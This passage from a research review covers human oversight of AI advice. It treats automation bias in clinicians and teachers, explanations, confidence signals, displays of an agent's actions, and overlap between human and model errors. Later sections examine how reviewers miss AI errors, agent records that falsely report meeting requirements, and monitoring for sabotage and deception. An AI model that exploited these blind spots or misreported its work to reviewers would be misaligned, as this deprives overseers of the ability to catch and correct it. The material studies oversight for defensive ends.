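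The trial has important limits. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the results. Real malfunctions are often intermittent or subtler than a slide to 0%. The last block combined total failure with mismatched pictures, so their effects are hard to separate. Participants had no patient to examine and no vital signs, although they were also free from the interruptions and time pressure of a ward. Experience made no detectable difference, but a trial with 11 experienced doctors could easily miss one.

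### Outcomes that contradict the AI

The participants in the heart-sound trial might have done better if someone had told them the right answers. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors feedback. In the first experiment, 105 doctors saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an experimental drug. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. After each decision, the screen showed whether the patient had recovered.

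The labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The drug's effectiveness is the difference between the two rates:

effectiveness = P(recovery | drug) − P(recovery | no drug) = 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50

The right answer was therefore 50 on the 0 to 100 scale the doctors used at the end. In a second experiment, with 118 other doctors, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero.

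| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | True value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: judged effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels in both experiments and still believed them after 60 outcomes. In the second experiment, they also judged a useless drug to be moderately effective.

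Part of the explanation is that the doctors' choices shaped the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to more of the patients with the favourable label, so more of those patients recovered. At the treatment rates in the table, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others. A doctor who only counted recoveries would think the AI had been right. As with Hogarth's example of the physician who spread typhoid while predicting it, the prediction led to its own confirmation.

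In the second experiment, the overall recovery rate was the same for both labels, but the doctors would have seen roughly 16 treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group and only 8 in the other. To discover that the drug did nothing, they had to compare treated patients with untreated ones. The typical doctor left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a good comparison.

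Believing the labels also led to fewer recoveries. If the doctors in the first experiment had treated both groups equally often, about five more of the 30 "less sensitive" patients would have recovered.

Vinas and colleagues discuss a more charitable reading. The doctors knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong reasons not to, and that is usually good practice. The researchers reply that the recovery rates should still have changed the doctors' minds about the drug. The second experiment supports them, since the doctors could have tested the drug by withholding it more often. The task was very artificial, though, and real doctors would know far more about a patient than one label.

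It is also unclear how much the mistakes depended on the labels coming from an AI, because no group saw the same labels from a human source. In earlier experiments by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes with a classification that the researchers had not attributed to an AI.

### Wrong advice from any source

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the recommendations on three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

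Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), answers earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings for and against each one, the choice of a top diagnosis, and sensible next steps. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and doctors with some flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their top diagnoses were correct 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about twice the average drop. The team has since tested a behavioural nudge against the bias.

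Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A senior colleague who confidently suggested the wrong diagnosis might have misled the same doctors just as badly. The trial would then show that doctors are vulnerable to bad advice, but not that they are especially vulnerable to AI.

The trial can't resolve this objection, because nobody received the same errors from a human. It also had no group without a chatbot. The comparison group got good advice, so part of the 14-point gap may reflect the benefit of that advice rather than harm from the errors.

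How much of the gap is due to harm depends on how much good advice helps. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that GPT-4 helped very little, as 50 American physicians scored a median of 76% with it and 74% without it. By those figures, most of the gap would be due to harm. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that the benefits may be larger when doctors have had AI training, as all of the doctors in Pakistan had.

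An experiment on school marking adds the missing comparison with a human source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check the mark on a student's exercise. The mark was always 5 out of 10 and always wrong. Some teachers read that a colleague had given it, while others read that an AI had. A list next to the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct and the student deserved 8, while in the lenient version, one was correct and the student deserved 2.

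In the harsh version, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark when the 5 came from a colleague, and 1.58 points when it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimate that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%.

Zwaan and colleagues are largely right about where the effect comes from. Teachers left much of the error in place when they thought a colleague had made it, and only somewhat more when it was labelled as the AI's. Even the 1.38 points may not be entirely due to the wrong mark, since no group marked the exercise without seeing one. Their objection matters less to someone running a hospital or a school, who needs to know how often staff will pass on the AI's errors, even if they would pass on a colleague's almost as often.

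The reason for the extra deference to the AI is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers seeing a harsh AI as more competent. But that is hard to reconcile with teachers rating the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so the ratings may partly be attempts to justify those marks.

The teachers could work out the right mark by counting to five, and most of them had expertise in marking. The experiment therefore separates noticing an error from correcting it. Real marking would usually be harder, because teachers are not given a list of which answers are right. Teachers may also take less care over a survey rewarded with a €0.50 charity donation than over a student's actual grade.

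In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* (2026), teachers rated the same paper lower for quality and originality when a detection report estimated that AI had written a large share of it, even though the report didn't grade the paper. Red highlighting in the report made the drop larger for several ratings. The experiment didn't compare the report with a human accuser, so it can't show whether teachers would have given a colleague's suspicion the same weight.

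### Doses that looked wrong

Intensive-care doctors did much better in a simulation at Imperial College London, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 38 doctors went on a ward round of six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient was a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. The doctors examined each patient and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. After seeing an AI's recommended doses, they could revise their own, and they said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

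Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The doctors stopped 83% of these, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The nurse also followed a script and tried up to three times to persuade each doctor to accept one unsafe recommendation. Only two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it.

Several features of the simulation made the errors visible:

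- The unsafe doses were extreme. One recommendation sharply increased a vasopressor for a patient who already had high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.
- The doctors had the patient, the chart and the monitor in front of them, and had already settled on a dose.
- They had no time pressure.
- They knew that the AI had done well on past data but that nobody had tested it on new patients.
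- The researchers asked them directly whether they would stop the AI.

The size of the errors probably mattered most. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2025), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that doctors in a pilot agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that defining unsafe so conservatively may lead them to overestimate how often doctors would stop a bad recommendation. By contrast, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a public record of the chatbot trial, describes the planted errors as subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

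The doctors' eye movements fit this explanation. Among the 19 doctors with usable recordings, eyes settled on the AI's screen about 960 times in unsafe cases and 700 times in safe ones. The doctors didn't look at the patient, chart or monitor any more often in unsafe cases. They seem to have recognised a strange number by comparing it with the one they already had in mind, without investigating where the AI's number came from.

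Having an answer in mind can't be the whole explanation, since the judge-first group in the heart-sound trial had one too. The form of the AI's output probably also made a difference. A recommended dose that is ten times too high looks further off than one that is 10% too high, but an answer of only "normal" or "abnormal" doesn't show how wrong the program is.

Experts also find it harder to catch an AI's mistakes once they have come to trust it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility. The intensive-care doctors saw only one safe recommendation before an unsafe one could appear, so they had less time to form a habit of agreeing.

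A doctor who stops a bad recommendation can still be influenced by it. The intensive-care doctors changed their own prescriptions in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's. They changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe recommendations, compared with 0.01 after safe ones. The doctors who changed their doses most tended to be those who asked for help, so a senior colleague might have caught many of these changes.

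### Rejecting good advice

The same doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. In signal detection theory, a catch rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 29% give a respectable sensitivity of about 1.5. But the false alarms would be a serious problem outside the simulation, where hopefully fewer than a third of the AI's recommendations would be unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe and the doctors behaved the same way, then out of 10,000 recommendations they would stop 83 unsafe ones and 2,871 safe ones, so fewer than 3% of their interventions would prevent harm.

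The headline comparison of 92% with 29% also makes the doctors look a little better than they were. The 92% includes requests for a senior opinion, but the 29% doesn't, and the doctors requested one in 36% of safe cases. If these requests were included, the rate for safe recommendations would be between 36% and 65%.

Some doctors who rejected a safe dose, however, may have had good reasons to prefer another. Nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient with sepsis, and the doctors' initial prescriptions for the same patient varied widely.

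The teachers in the marking experiment might also have rejected the AI too readily. They rated it well below a human colleague on fairness, intent and responsibility, particularly when its mark was too generous. This could lead them to correct a lenient AI more strictly than a lenient colleague, or even to lower the mark below what the student deserved.

In the lenient version, teachers' marks were 1.81 points from the fair mark with the AI label and 1.93 with the colleague label, a difference that chance could easily explain. Leaving out the teachers who went past the fair mark didn't change the results. The experiment is good evidence that teachers under-correct a harsh AI, but little evidence that they over-correct a lenient one. Goulas and colleagues report signs that low opinions of the AI led to stricter corrections of lenient marks, but the overall effect was too small to distinguish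 from zero.

The evidence that people ignore good advice is stronger. In Goh and colleagues' trial of GPT-4 for diagnosis, the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, but physicians who could use it scored only two points higher. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) also found that people gave AI predictions too little weight. They attribute this largely to people's overconfidence in the precision of their own evidence.

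The participants in that experiment also put in less effort when the AI was confident. People can therefore rely on an AI too little and too much in the same task, by generally undervaluing its advice and by looking less carefully when it is confident. Campaigning to make reviewers more sceptical would address only the second problem and might worsen the first. Participants in the heart-sound trial showed nearly the opposite of overconfidence, perhaps because they had heard that the AI was 96% accurate and rated their own skill at listening to hearts as only average.

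### What the averages hide

An older line of research compares people and AI over whole tasks, without singling out the AI's failures. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI outperformed people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), which include most review work. In tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19) but not distinguishable from zero.

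The most important factor was whether people or the AI performed the task better. Combining them beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. Expertise was a weaker guide, since the type of participant made no significant difference.

These results predate most research on chatbots, but the same team's later *AutoAnalysis* found a similar overall pattern for generative AI. Experiments with planted failures test whether reviewers catch an AI's errors, which neither set of averages can show. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who accepts everything will also be right 95% of the time but will catch none of the errors.

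The heart-sound trial also shows a limit to the rule that human-AI combinations do well when the human is better than the AI. From the second block onwards, people's unaided answers were more accurate than the AI's, so by this rule the combination should have beaten both. Instead, it fell below the unaided baseline in all three blocks. One explanation is that being better than the AI helps only if people know they are. In many of the pooled experiments, the AI's accuracy presumably stayed constant, so people could learn how far to trust it. In the heart-sound trial, the AI's accuracy collapsed within 40 recordings, but the 96% figure participants had heard at the start did not change.

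## Experiments on explanations, confidence signals and AI assistants

All the doctors in the heart-sound trial knew about the AI's reliability was an accuracy figure that was no longer true. Designers often try to give reviewers more information, such as reasons for each answer, a record of what the system did, or an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Each aid could expose errors in a different way, but would also miss some.

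| Aid | What the reviewer sees | How it could expose an error | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature explanation | The words, numbers or image regions that counted most | The program relied on something irrelevant | The evidence looks relevant but the answer is wrong |
| Example explanation | Similar past cases, with the program's answers and the true ones | The program got the similar cases wrong | The program got the similar cases right and this one wrong |
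| Written reasoning | An argument for the answer | A step contradicts what the reviewer can see | The reviewer can't check the steps |
| Record of an agent's actions | Searches, clicks and sources | A step is missing or went wrong | The record is long and the error small |
| Confidence signal | An estimated chance of being right | A low figure draws attention | The program is wrong with a high figure |
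| AI assistant | Alternative answers, or parts of the task already done | A better answer appears | The assistant makes the same mistake |

### Explanations and the cost of checking

Researchers originally hoped that people could spot an AI's wrong answers by the visibly bad reasons it gave for them. In early experiments, people who got AI advice with explanations did better than people who worked alone. This doesn't show that the explanations helped them spot errors, because the AI was usually much more accurate than they were, and anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

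Bansal and colleagues removed that advantage in 2021 by choosing tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, such as judging whether a review was positive. People with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone, but they did just as well without explanations, when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes the explanations as making people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

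*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Suppose an AI has to decide whether a maze has a way through, and answers yes. A person who sees only the answer must trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are also slow to solve but quick to check.

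A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia, stating that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, settles where he was born. Most explanations don't settle the answer like this. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't prove that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. A program can therefore give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer. A person who spots the bad reason may reject the answer, and even a more careful person has to do the task from scratch.

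Even a drawn path does not always let a person check the AI's answer. If the path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have a way through. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the AI's chosen exit proves little, because the person needs to compare the shortest paths to all three. Similarly, an argument for one diagnosis does not rule out that another fits better.

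When people can check answers reliably, even a poor AI does not lower their accuracy. Fok and Weld imagine a person who labels images correctly 80% of the time and an AI that is correct 10% of the time. If the person always recognises the AI's correct answers and labels the other images alone, the expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82.

Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, where the AI's answer and confidence were enough without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known, which may have made them more likely to call a borderline explanation verifiable if it had worked.

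Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. They tested this in five maze studies with 731 people and a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On harder mazes, where following a path saved much more work, explanations reduced this over-reliance. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to read and when correct answers earned more money. These results count against the view that people simply can't resist an AI's answer.

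Suppose 5% of an AI's outputs are wrong, a missed error adds an hour to the reviewer's later work, and a check always finds the error. Accepting an output unchecked then adds an average of 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes of work, so a check saves time only if it takes less than three minutes. If the AI improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, the check has to take less than 36 seconds. When an error harms a patient or a claimant rather than the reviewer, the reviewer has even less personal reason to check.

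### How people come to overrule an AI

The effect of an explanation also depends on what the reviewer already believes. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they used an AI. Some predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and others guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone first answered 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases with the AI's answers, six of which were wrong. Half the cases came with feature-based explanations and the other half with example-based ones.

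The participants drew on three kinds of intuition:

- *Intuition about the outcome* is a sense of what the answer should be. One participant who knew about lorry driving ignored the AI's low estimate of a driver's income.
- *Intuition about features* is a sense of which details matter and how they combine. For example, a participant noticed that the AI had picked out the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct".
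- *Intuition about the AI's limits* is a sense of when the program is unreliable, such as when the case is unusual or the program has failed on similar ones.

Each kind of intuition can lead people to overrule the AI. They may feel strongly that the answer is different, find something in the explanation that discredits it, or recognise a sign that the task is beyond the program's abilities. They may still be wrong in all three situations.

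Feature explanations weakened people's own sense of the answer. The highlighting drew readers to the coloured words and away from the rest of the text, and people with only a weak view of their own often deferred to the AI. In the cases where the AI was wrong and feature explanations were shown, participants were right 40% of the time before seeing the AI's answer and explanation and 21% of the time afterwards, based on Chen and colleagues' counts pooled across both tasks.

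Example explanations lowered accuracy much less when the AI was wrong, from 49% for people alone to 44% with the AI. Overall accuracy rose to about 71% on both tasks, compared with about 60% for people alone and 62.5% for the AI alone.

Most of that benefit came from one clear warning sign, the program's mistakes on similar cases. Each example explanation showed the two most similar cases from the program's training data, with the program's answers and the true ones. The program had got both cases wrong in 23 of the 78 instances where its current answer was wrong, and in none where its current answer was right. Participants gave the right answer in 20 of those 23 instances, but in only 14 of the other 55. People could therefore learn something from the examples about the program's reliability on that kind of case, which they can't learn from a list of important words.

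The study was small and exploratory, and most participants had experience with machine learning, so they may have been unusually good at reading such signs. The warning also requires past cases with known answers, which a hospital may have but a company using an agent for a new task may not.

### Explanations in fluent prose

Language models can write an explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. Participants saw answers from an AI that was right on ten of the photographs. The answers came with a confidence figure alone, or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

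| What accompanied the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Across the rows, the more an aid helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. Written explanations still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would produce a larger overall gain than the confidence figure alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A designer who looked only at average accuracy would choose written explanations, even though people rescued the fewest cases with them.

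The explanations rarely described signs that weren't there. More often, they interpreted an ambiguous feature to fit the answer, such as by treating the slight asymmetry of an unusual mole as a sign of melanoma. This error is hard to catch without knowing how much asymmetry is normal.

Primary care doctors did better. Xu and colleagues gave 153 of them a harder task, naming the skin condition in their own words, and found that they benefited from AI help whether or not the AI was right. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the doctors gained most from the prediction alone and least from written explanations. Xu suggests that clinicians compare the explanation with a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form one.

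However, the doctors may have been less resilient than they appeared. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that a wrong AI could change. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, written explanations also made doctors defer particularly strongly to the AI if they saw them before forming their own view.

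Other studies of clinicians disagree about whether explanations help. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports an experiment in which a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The explanations showed that the model was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this didn't help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy. By contrast, Aslan's *The Effect of AI Explanations on Medical Experts Detecting Misdiagnosis* reports preliminary results from 202 medical experts that favour feature explanations for detecting an AI's wrong diagnosis. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that text explanations caused over-reliance in a clinical setting, and that adding heat maps reduced it.

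Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report the best result for written reasoning in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got the model's diagnosis with little or no explanation. This fits the argument about verification, because many of the steps were claims about the patient or the scan that a radiologist could check.

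The reasoning doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. The model diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly (80%) when it reasoned step by step and 15 (75%) when it didn't. Radiologists who accepted all of the model's diagnoses would have gained five percentage points from that one extra correct case.

### Following an agent's work

An agent that browses the web or writes files takes a series of actions, any of which can go wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research on how to show those actions to a reviewer, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent in the studies, Magentic-UI, normally shows its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots.

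In the opening study, people used this standard display while the agent carried out everyday tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the full record tedious to read, and several looked closely only if the final answer seemed odd.

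The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished tasks. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. In the aquarium example, the list would show whether the agent had found each ticket price and what it had assumed about the family. People who missed errors often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew attention to that process. However, each display was tested on different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so harder tasks could explain some of the differences.

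For the final study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into the full record, with links from each item to the relevant action and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one, and half the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the standard one, which is not a meaningful improvement. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one, though the confidence interval for this difference includes zero.

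The reported averages imply that the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms, since participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display also made people more confident when they missed an error, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With the standard display, they were noticeably less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one, but with the new display they were equally confident in both cases. These figures are rough because there were only 11 missed errors per display, but they suggest that people lost a useful feeling of doubt.

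The display's design may explain why. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so the reviewer saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. A checklist like this can draw attention to a forgotten requirement or a doubtful assumption, but it repeats any false statement in the agent's record. Participants also wanted to know what the agent hadn't done, such as which sources it had skipped, which a list of completed steps leaves out.

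### Calibration and discrimination

Reviewers could use a confidence signal to decide where to look without reading anything. For this, the signal needs good *discrimination* as well as good *calibration*. It has good calibration if its percentages match reality, so that 80% of the answers marked "80% sure" are right. It has good discrimination if right answers tend to get higher figures than wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

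In this invented example, three programs each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. The reviewer has time to check only the answers with the lower confidence figure.

| Program | Confidence figures | Calibrated? | AUROC | Errors among the answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every answer | Yes | 0.50 | No lower group to check |
| B | 90% on 60 answers, of which 6 are wrong; 65% on 40 answers, of which 14 are wrong | Yes | 0.69 | 14 of 20 |
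| C | 40% on every right answer, 30% on every wrong one | No | 1.00 | 20 of 20 |

Program A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help the reviewer find the errors. Program C's percentages are badly calibrated, yet they separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Program B is the most realistic. Its figures direct the reviewer to most of the errors, but six wrong answers have 90% confidence, and Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking results suggest that people would check these least carefully.

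Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured both properties on a large set of questions. The AUROC of the models' stated confidence was 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash, close to that of program B. The usual remedy for poor calibration is to rescale the confidence figures with a formula, but this can't improve discrimination if the formula keeps them in the same order. Rescaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between 4 and 9 percentage points across all tasks combined, but the gap stayed at 14 to 18 points within a single kind of task. Most reviewers work on one kind of task, so they would face the larger gap.

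Another way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. This can't expose an error that the model makes every time. When a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged whether an agent's record contained sabotage, it gave the same answer all five times on 62% of the items. The AUROC of its agreement was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance level.

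### When people and models make the same mistakes

Even a perfect warning does not help if the reviewer also gets the flagged case wrong. Shi and colleagues therefore studied how far human and AI errors overlapped on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, most of them about AI safety. Some questions were about whether a household robot should carry out a plan, or whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive. Others tested facts, reasoning or cultural knowledge. They recruited 416 people through the online platform Prolific and collected 35,613 judgements, three per question under each of three conditions. They took the most common answer among the three raters as the committee's answer.

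Without any AI help, the committees were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The combined results were:

| | Committee right | Committee wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet right** | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| **Sonnet wrong** | 12.7% | 22.0% |

Let *H* be 1 when the committee is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let *A* do the same for the model. Shi and colleagues define the *opportunity* (Ω) as the share of questions on which the committee could correct the model, and the *risk* (*R*) as the share on which it could spoil a right answer:

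Ω = P(H = 1, A = 0) = 12.7%

R = P(H = 0, A = 1) = 15.5%

An ideal rule that always picked a right answer when either source had one would score P(A = 1) + Ω, or 78.0%. It would beat the better source by the smaller of Ω and *R*, here 12.7 points.

The opportunity would be larger if people and the model made their mistakes independently. The overlap is the difference between how often both are wrong and how often independent errors would coincide:

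C = P(H = 0, A = 0) − P(H = 0) × P(A = 0) = 0.220 − 0.375 × 0.347 ≈ 0.090

Independent errors would give an opportunity of 0.625 × 0.347, or about 21.7%. Subtracting the overlap of 9.0 points leaves the observed 12.7%.

Sonnet's errors were more strongly correlated with Gemini's (0.60) than people's errors were with the models' (0.41). Although the committees were less accurate overall than Gemini, they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. An organisation choosing a second checker should therefore consider which errors the checker makes as well as how many.

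### AI assistants that reduce the overlap's value

Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of AI assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with a short case for each. The researchers showed the candidates in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence to discourage raters from just accepting its top answer. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest for the raters.

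| Assistance | Accuracy on all questions | When the same model's benchmark answer was wrong | When it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

With Sonnet's help, the committees' overall accuracy hardly changed, but they became much worse at correcting the model. The share of questions on which they could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, or from roughly 500 questions to 280. They gained about as much on the questions Sonnet already got right, where their help wasn't needed.

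Committees rejected 89.7% of the unsafe detailed robot plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions. With help, they also accepted more of the safe plans. Part of the change may be what signal detection theory calls a shift in criterion, in this case towards acceptance. Such a shift makes oversight worse when accepting an unsafe plan does much more harm than refusing a safe one.

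Offering raters alternatives rarely corrected Sonnet's errors. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on questions about which of two replies a person preferred. They couldn't see which candidate Sonnet preferred, so probably either the arguments misled them or they, like Sonnet, found the wrong answer plausible.

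In one example, a trading agent bought shares after an insider's tip and disclosed the tip in its report to a manager. The correct label was "not deceptive", and all three unassisted raters chose it. All three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates chose "deceptive", although they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

Splitting up the question often left raters little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its work. The smaller questions could also lead raters to make errors that Gemini didn't. In one case, Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from a chain of birth dates by itself, but it showed raters only the intermediate questions. The three raters each relied on a different fact that Gemini had supplied, and each named a different wrong director.

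Both methods improved accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when groups of people should be treated differently, but Sonnet's candidates reduced accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions. This was partly an unfair test, because the assistants couldn't search the web, while the models that provided the benchmark answers could. A rater may therefore have seen a different answer from the one the researchers used to classify the question.

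The comparison is also observational. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so differences between the raters could explain some of the results. Only 11 people made all the unassisted judgements on the robot plans, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted conditions. The committees consisted of three paid online raters, and trained safety staff might behave differently. Voting can also magnify a shared bias. When the researchers counted individual raters and gave each dataset equal weight, accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell by 12.6 points with candidates and 10.8 with smaller questions. Those drops are still large, and they fit the randomised skin-cancer experiment, in which aids that helped when the AI was right did harm when it was wrong.

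### Choosing whose answer to use

An organisation might avoid influencing its reviewers by collecting the human and AI answers separately and using a rule to choose between them, which researchers call *routing*. The rule improves on the AI only if it picks the human answer more often when only the human is right than when only the AI is right.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. They used the test results to choose the best rule for each combination, which favours routing, but the average result was still 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human and AI answers. Some combinations gained a little. For example, Sonnet and the unassisted committees together scored 67.9% on the test questions, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone, but an ideal rule would have scored 79.1%.

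The missed opportunities were concentrated in robot safety, deception and sabotage, where oversight matters most. Three rules all missed the same human corrections in these areas, about 59% of those available, but jointly missed only 3% to 4% on the other datasets. One rule chose a side based on how consistently each answered, and in the other two a language model read the question and chose. When Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times, the consistency rule gave no reason to prefer the committee, and this alone blocked 39 corrections of unsafe robot plans.

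Better confidence signals might close some of this gap, and so might aids that leave the reviewer's judgement more independent. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues, who found that raters relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict.

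## Experiments on procedures: judging first, nudges, checklists and structured corrections

An organisation can protect a reviewer's independence by changing the order of the work. A procedure can also set what the reviewer examines and what must happen next. For example, a hospital could hide a program's markings until the radiologist has recorded a reading, require a second look at the places where the program tends to miss bleeds, and send every disagreement to a colleague. These checks would happen whether or not the radiologist suspected an error.

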